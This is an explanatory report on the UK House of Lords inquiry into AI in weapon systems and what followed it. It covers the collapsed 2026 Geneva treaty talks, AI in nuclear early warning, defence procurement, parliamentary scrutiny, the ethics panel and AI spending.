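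Campaigners criticised the report from the opposite side. Drone Wars UK belongs to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants meaningful human control over all autonomous weapons and a ban on those that target people. The committee's test was whether a weapon could comply with existing law, so it might have allowed a machine to select human targets if the machine did so accurately enough. Drone Wars UK thought the report was in many respects a road map for bringing AI into weapons and building public support for it. It still welcomed what it called the committee's "unequivocal" support for an international treaty, though the committee's own wording was less definite.

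The group was much harsher about the government's reply, which it called a public relations document. It complained that the ministry described talks with "likeminded nations", when the difficult and necessary work was to persuade states that disagreed. It also noted that the government promised to hold those who used military AI illegally to account, while naming Israel as a partner. Israel was reportedly using machine learning to identify targets in Gaza at the time. Lord Lisvane told the House that these reports were clear evidence that states urgently needed an international instrument.

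Lord Clement-Jones asked the minister in his closing questions whether the government would support the call by the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the International Committee of the Red Cross for states to negotiate a legally binding instrument by 2026. The minister said he would reply in writing. The deadline gave the CCW about two and a half years. Its expert group adopted a report in September 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) says the two countries had weakened that report. States then met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference, which could have opened formal negotiations.

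In a video message, Guterres urged the delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, links the renewed demand for a treaty to the growing use of autonomous weapons, especially drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and civil wars in Africa. A clear majority of states initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to do so within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

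The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one state could stop the rest. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. Over the following hours, the majority gave up one element after another. The proposed protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and by about two on Saturday morning the draft left open whether it would be binding at all. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three. The conference finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

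Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, reports that the talks will now continue until 2028. States have therefore missed the Secretary-General's target for finishing negotiations, which they have not even begun. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, names Russia, the United States and Israel as the opponents of a binding treaty. Løvold does not name the UK among the states that weakened the text, but he does not show that it pressed for a stronger one either.

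Lord Hamilton's forecast has so far proved nearly right. The minister's argument that a binding agreement would be a gift to the UK's adversaries looks weaker, at least for Russia, which had the chance to accept one in Geneva and instead worked through the night to prevent it. Russia may have wanted to protect its own use of such weapons in Ukraine, or expected other states to hold it to the rules more closely than the minister supposed.

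Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW. A treaty negotiated elsewhere would not need Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country unless it joined. The UK would then have to decide, as the Earl of Erroll had described with cluster munitions, whether to join a treaty that many of its friends had signed and accept restrictions that some of its enemies had refused.

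## Nuclear command, defence procurement and accountability to Parliament

The committee accepted AI in most weapons as long as people stayed in control of it. It made an exception for nuclear command, control and communications, the systems for warning of attack, deciding on nuclear use and passing on orders. It wanted no AI in these systems and asked the government to lead international efforts to agree a ban.

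### Nuclear warning and the decision to launch

Hansard records that Lord Lisvane, who opened the April 2024 debate, said machine learning could make early warning systems better at detecting an attack, help analysts compare intelligence from many sources, and help protect command networks against cyberattack. He warned that an enemy might hack an AI tool or poison its training data, and that leaders might take its output as fact when it was only a statistical correlation. He also expected AI to leave less time for decisions.

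The last danger can arise when both sides have faster systems. Each may fear that the other will act first, and neither will feel able to wait, even though faster analysis ought to give leaders longer to think. In a UK Parliament transcript, one witness to the inquiry is particularly worried about this happening between nuclear-armed states.

The government replied that it would maintain human political control of the UK's nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and that it was encouraging other nuclear states to make the same commitment. Baroness Goldie, then a defence minister, had already made this pledge in almost the same words in the House of Lords' *Nuclear Weapons* (2023). That debate took place on the day the committee published its call for evidence, so the pledge did not result from the committee's inquiry.

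The committee's ban and the government's pledge would treat a machine that only gives advice differently. Suppose a program studies satellite and radar data and shows the prime minister whether missiles are on their way. The program is consistent with the pledge because only the prime minister can order a launch, but the ban would remove it.

Suppose also that the program detects 99.9% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In a quiet period, when the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, it will produce about 100 false alarms for every real one. In a crisis, when the chance is one in a thousand, about ten alarms in eleven will be real. The program's error rates are the same in both cases, and it may display the same message. A prime minister who took "99.9%" as the probability of an attack would be badly wrong in the quiet period. The detection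 rate itself would be doubtful, because nobody has data from real nuclear attacks and developers would have to test the program on simulations.

An enemy who tampered with the data could make the alarm wrong without anyone in the room being able to tell. The prime minister would still control the weapons, but would be deciding on false information. People may also be too ready to accept a machine's advice. According to UK Parliament, the committee discussed this "bias to believe" at its session with Muffy Calder, along with the opposite habit of ignoring a machine that has often been wrong. Either could be disastrous when the warning is about nuclear missiles.

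Lord Stevens told doubters to look up Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The Earl of Erroll recalled a similar scare in the United States, when faulty sensors seemed to show an attack until somebody noticed that the picture did not look right. He thought AI might have spotted the fault sooner or done the opposite, so he wanted a person to be able to intervene.

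The UK could probably give up using AI to warn of nuclear attack more easily than some other states. It always has a submarine with nuclear missiles at sea, which an enemy would struggle to find and destroy, so a prime minister can wait to see whether an alarm is real. Leaders who fear losing their land-based missiles in a first strike have less time. A British ban would not affect the warnings those leaders receive, which is a good reason for the committee to have asked for an international ban.

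Such a ban would be difficult to write and to check. One of the inquiry's nuclear witnesses pointed out, in a UK Parliament transcript, that "AI" is a broad term covering several fields and many uses, from data analysis to guidance. States would have to agree which of these to prohibit, and inspectors could not easily check the software in a rival's command centre. A total ban would also give up the benefits for cyber defence. Lord Lisvane seemed to allow for some AI when he told Army Technology that AI-enabled intelligence gathering might feed into political and military decisions, though he emphasised the risk of "consigning decisions" to AI. This is closer to the government's position than the recommendation was. A narrower ban could prohibit the use of AI to judge whether an attack has begun but allow its use to protect the networks.

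In the debate, Lord Lisvane said the possible consequences were so grave that the government should at least lead efforts towards a prohibition. Lord Hamilton shared his concern about leaving everything to machines, but asked only that humans keep control. The Earl of Minto, replying for the government, called on the other nuclear states to match the British commitment.

Labour ministers have kept the pledge and its wording. In the Ministry of Defence's *Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a written answer from February 2025, Lord Coaker declined to discuss the details of nuclear command but said that research into the risks of AI was under way. In May 2025 an MP asked whether AI had supported routine nuclear operations or nuclear policy, and Luke Pollard, another defence minister, replied that routine operations continued to meet "the highest standards and controls", according to the ministry. He gave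 much the same assurance in March 2026 in the ministry's *Nuclear Weapons* (2026), when the research was still under way. None of these answers rules out the use of AI in the warnings and assessments that reach a prime minister.

The pledge has also had more success abroad than the ban. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which likewise leaves room for AI advice. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, wants governments to go further. Its *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warned that states were already integrating AI without adequate safety frameworks, and urged every nuclear power to carry out a fail-safe review that takes account of AI. Such a review looks for ways error, accident or interference could lead to nuclear use. The UK could conduct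 one without waiting for a treaty, and could test a warning program against false data before anyone relies on it.

### Buying from technology firms

When ministers gave evidence on 7 September 2023, Lord Lisvane began with the Commons Defence Committee's findings on defence procurement. The committee's July report, *It is broke — and it's time to fix it*, had called the system "highly bureaucratic, overly stratified, far too ponderous" and criticised its "very poor accountability". The Lords committee heard similar complaints and added that the Ministry of Defence lacked capability in software and data. James Cartlidge, the procurement minister, agreed that the system needed reform.

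Paul Lincoln, the ministry's second permanent secretary, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that a new process called Commercial X had cut the average time to agree a contract from about 240 days to 120, and that the ministry hoped to reduce it much further. He said the ministry had also set a limit of three years for software projects and five for conventional equipment, with possible exceptions.

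Halving the contracting time is an improvement, but 120 days is only about a ninth of a three-year project. An AI model that the ministry chose at the start could be badly out of date by the end. Cartlidge's remedy was to accept equipment that met perhaps 70% of the requirement and then improve it in service. This suits software well, although each significant change to a weapon may need new tests and another legal review. Lord Hamilton had been in the ministry when it adopted a different rule, to set a requirement and keep to it. He said the armed forces had never managed this, and he feared that taking up new ideas from small companies would add cost and delay.

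The committee proposed that experienced executives from outside the ministry should overhaul its procurement of AI. They would recommend how to set clear objectives for a system before buying it and how to monitor it afterwards, with regular independent audits. Suppliers would have to support their software for as long as it remained in use. The UK Government agreed that outside expertise was valuable and promised to examine its options, "potentially including an independent body". Lord Lisvane welcomed this but noted that the reply contained no detail on how the ministry would create standards for testing.

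Lord Mitchell thought the officials' temperament was part of the problem, though he admitted he was guessing. He told the Lords that the ministry was comfortable buying hardware from companies such as Lockheed Martin, BAE Systems and Raytheon, but that AI came from informal "tech bros" in Silicon Valley. He wanted "translators" between the two. He also said the committee itself had fallen behind. Its report left out the weapons company Anduril and mentioned the chip designer Nvidia in only one footnote, though by April 2024 Nvidia was the third most valuable company on the American stock market. This is better evidence of how fast the industry was moving than of any fault in the officials.

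Baroness Doocey, a member of the committee, asked Lincoln how the ministry's AI salaries compared with private-sector ones. He said that a new pay framework for data and digital staff added about 10%. When she replied that this meant nothing to her without a comparison, he said that salaries could be about half the private-sector level, or less, depending on the role. He had no figures for how many people had left. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes expected many specialists to leave after five or seven years, but thought the country would still benefit if they went to the intelligence agencies or to industry.

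The country may benefit, but the ministry still loses the people who know why it bought a system and where the system tends to fail. The committee blamed civil service pay grades and recommended either new pay scales or secondments from private firms. The government promised more flexible allowances, a senior official to lead on AI skills and more staff exchanges with technology companies. Lord Mitchell was not sure that ministers had heard the proposal for secondments, although the promised exchanges were similar. Secondments would bring in knowledge quickly, but the ministry would have to keep staff seconded from a supplier out of decisions about that supplier's bids.

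Lord Stevens was more worried about excessive caution. He said that some people in defence still had a peacetime habit of minimising risk, and that Parliament should encourage a greater appetite for it "within carefully set parameters". Since most AI research now happens in private companies, he wanted the ministry's budget holders to have considerable freedom to try new kinds of contract and partnership, without MPs and peers censuring them for every failure. He thought the signal to the Royal Navy should be to "proceed with speed". Lord Houghton likewise asked the minister not to let undue caution hold back progress.

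Their argument is strongest for trials. If the ministry pays for ten small experiments and six fail, it has lost some money and learned something. A weapon that attacks the wrong people is a more serious failure. Parliament could tolerate many more failed experiments without relaxing the tests that a weapon must pass before use.

Baroness Anderson told the Lords that a Labour government would appoint a national armaments director to lead procurement. Rupert Pearce, a former head of the satellite company Inmarsat, took up the post in October 2025. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 recommended time limits for agreeing contracts: two years for major platforms, one year for upgrades and three months for commercial technology. The government accepted them. The three-month limit is shorter than the 120 days that Lincoln reported Commercial X had achieved by 2023, but it covers only contracting,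 and a working system can still take years to arrive after the contract is signed.

In June 2025 the Commons Public Accounts Committee warned that the government had "a mountain to climb" in buying technology (Dunton, 2025, *MPs 'must wait' for answers to concerns about departments' tech procurement*). The committee was describing government as a whole, but its complaints about skills and accountability were close to Lord Mitchell's. In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*, the government agreed with the committee that two of the departments involved should clarify their responsibilities. A parliamentary group on AI took evidence about defence in September 2025, and Big Innovation Centre's report of that session, *AI in Military and Defence* (2026), still listed structural barriers to adopting AI quickly and called for reforms that would "deploy capability, not only discover it".

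*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that funding has grown, with the Defence Investment Plan allocating more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. It also describes an agreement that Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, signed with Ukraine in August 2026, which lets the UK train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. Laura Nolan had told the committee that this kind of data was scarce. In its February 2024 reply, the government had promised to pursue data-sharing with allies, and the agreement is a substantial step towards that. Cole and Wilkinson are less happy about the UK's dependence on American technology, and report that people in Westminster worry about a "kill switch". The committee's demand for support throughout a system's life would be hard to enforce if a foreign government could tell the supplier to stop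 providing it.

### Parliament and public consent

The committee wanted Parliament to have enough time and information to examine the ministry's AI policy, and said ministers must not use secrecy to "sidestep accountability". The government said parliamentary accountability was "of paramount importance". It pointed to the evidence and closed briefings it had given the inquiry, and promised to share suitable information about classified programmes. Lord Lisvane said the government had accepted the principle but seemed to have made no effort to show how it would work.

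The Earl of Erroll told the House that Parliament was "no good at scrutinising at high speed" and warned against overbearing scrutiny that slowed everything down. His objection would be a good one if peers wanted to approve each new piece of software. But they could do slower work well, such as examining the rules for testing weapons once a year and asking how often the ministry had made exceptions.

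On 7 September Lord Clement-Jones also asked Cartlidge how he knew what the public would accept. The minister replied that elections settle such matters, and that he did not know what the opinion polls showed. Lord Lisvane rejected the suggestion that an election result authorised every policy that followed. The ministry said in its written reply that it did not usually consult or poll the general public, and relied instead on outside experts, academics, campaign groups, public events and research by other departments.

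Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative who had not sat on the committee, cited the example of in vitro fertilisation. He said that creating human life in a laboratory had once seemed frightening, and that the inquiry led by Mary Warnock in the 1980s had helped the public to accept it. Warnock's subject involved no military secrets, but the ministry could still ask people whether a machine should ever select a human target, or how much risk to civilians they would accept, without describing any weapon.

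### The ethics panel

The ministry set up its AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021 to advise on and challenge its principles and policies. Members came from defence, industry, universities and civil society, and included critics of government policy. The panel had met five times by 7 September 2023 and met again later that month, when it considered how three research projects were applying the ministry's ethical principles.

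The Earl of Minto called the ministry's ethics panel "independent", but its chairman, Paul Lincoln, had told the committee that he was responsible to ministers for carrying out the defence AI strategy, which the panel was supposed to challenge. The members could still speak freely, and a chairman with authority could make sure that the ministry listened to them. The committee did not ask for a different chairman, but it did ask the ministry to publish the panel's membership, terms of reference, agendas and minutes, along with an annual report on transparency, and to let the panel examine ethics in armed conflict and in autonomous weapons.

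By the day of the debate, the government had kept part of this promise by publishing the minutes of all six panel meetings, the panel's membership and its terms of reference. It said the panel's remit already covered weapons, and that it was considering regular reports and a role for independent experts in sensitive cases.

### What the ministry spends on AI

The committee could not tell whether the UK was spending enough on military AI, because the ministry did not publish a figure. It recommended that the ministry publish one every year. The government replied that AI is usually a component of something larger, and that its cost is as hard to separate out as the cost of the AI in a smartphone. Lord Stevens agreed, and told the House that AI would become "financially impossible to demarcate".

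The Earl of Minto nevertheless gave some figures. Annual spending specifically on AI research had tripled over three years to more than £54 million in the last financial year, and totalled £115 million over the whole period. The ministry had some 250 AI projects under way or about to start. He thought investment outside pure research was probably nearer £400 million, but did not say over what period or how the ministry had estimated it. Lord St John of Bletso, a crossbencher, had wanted to know what share of the defence budget would go to AI weapons, but the figures do not include that share.

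The smartphone comparison shows why an exact total is impossible, but Parliament could make do with a rough one. The ministry could list the programmes that would not work without AI, with the full cost of each, and report any separate AI contracts alongside them. Elsewhere in its reply, the government said that the ministry's digital branch could record AI as a subcategory of spending, which would "support transparency". In the debate, the minister promised only to explore ways of giving a better picture in the medium term.

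The Defence Investment Plan's $6.6 billion for autonomous systems does not give the committee the figure it wanted. The sum includes hulls, airframes and engines, while much military AI is used in offices and intelligence centres. Parliament can see from the figure that ministers intend to buy many more autonomous systems, but not how much they will spend on the software or on testing it.

### Who keeps watch

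Lord Mitchell had pressed for a formal mechanism to keep the committee's report up to date, and complained that the government had ignored him. He asked the minister, the Earl of Minto, to suggest one, but the Earl did not do so in his reply. By then the committee no longer existed, and UK Parliament's *AI in Weapon Systems Committee* lists no current inquiries. A later parliamentary inquiry examined whether the UK could develop and deploy military AI. Its report acknowledged that the subject raised important ethical questions but did not address them, to avoid duplicating the Lords' work.

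In October 2026 Cole and Wilkinson were still calling for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. The same month, in *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) raised concerns about secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors.
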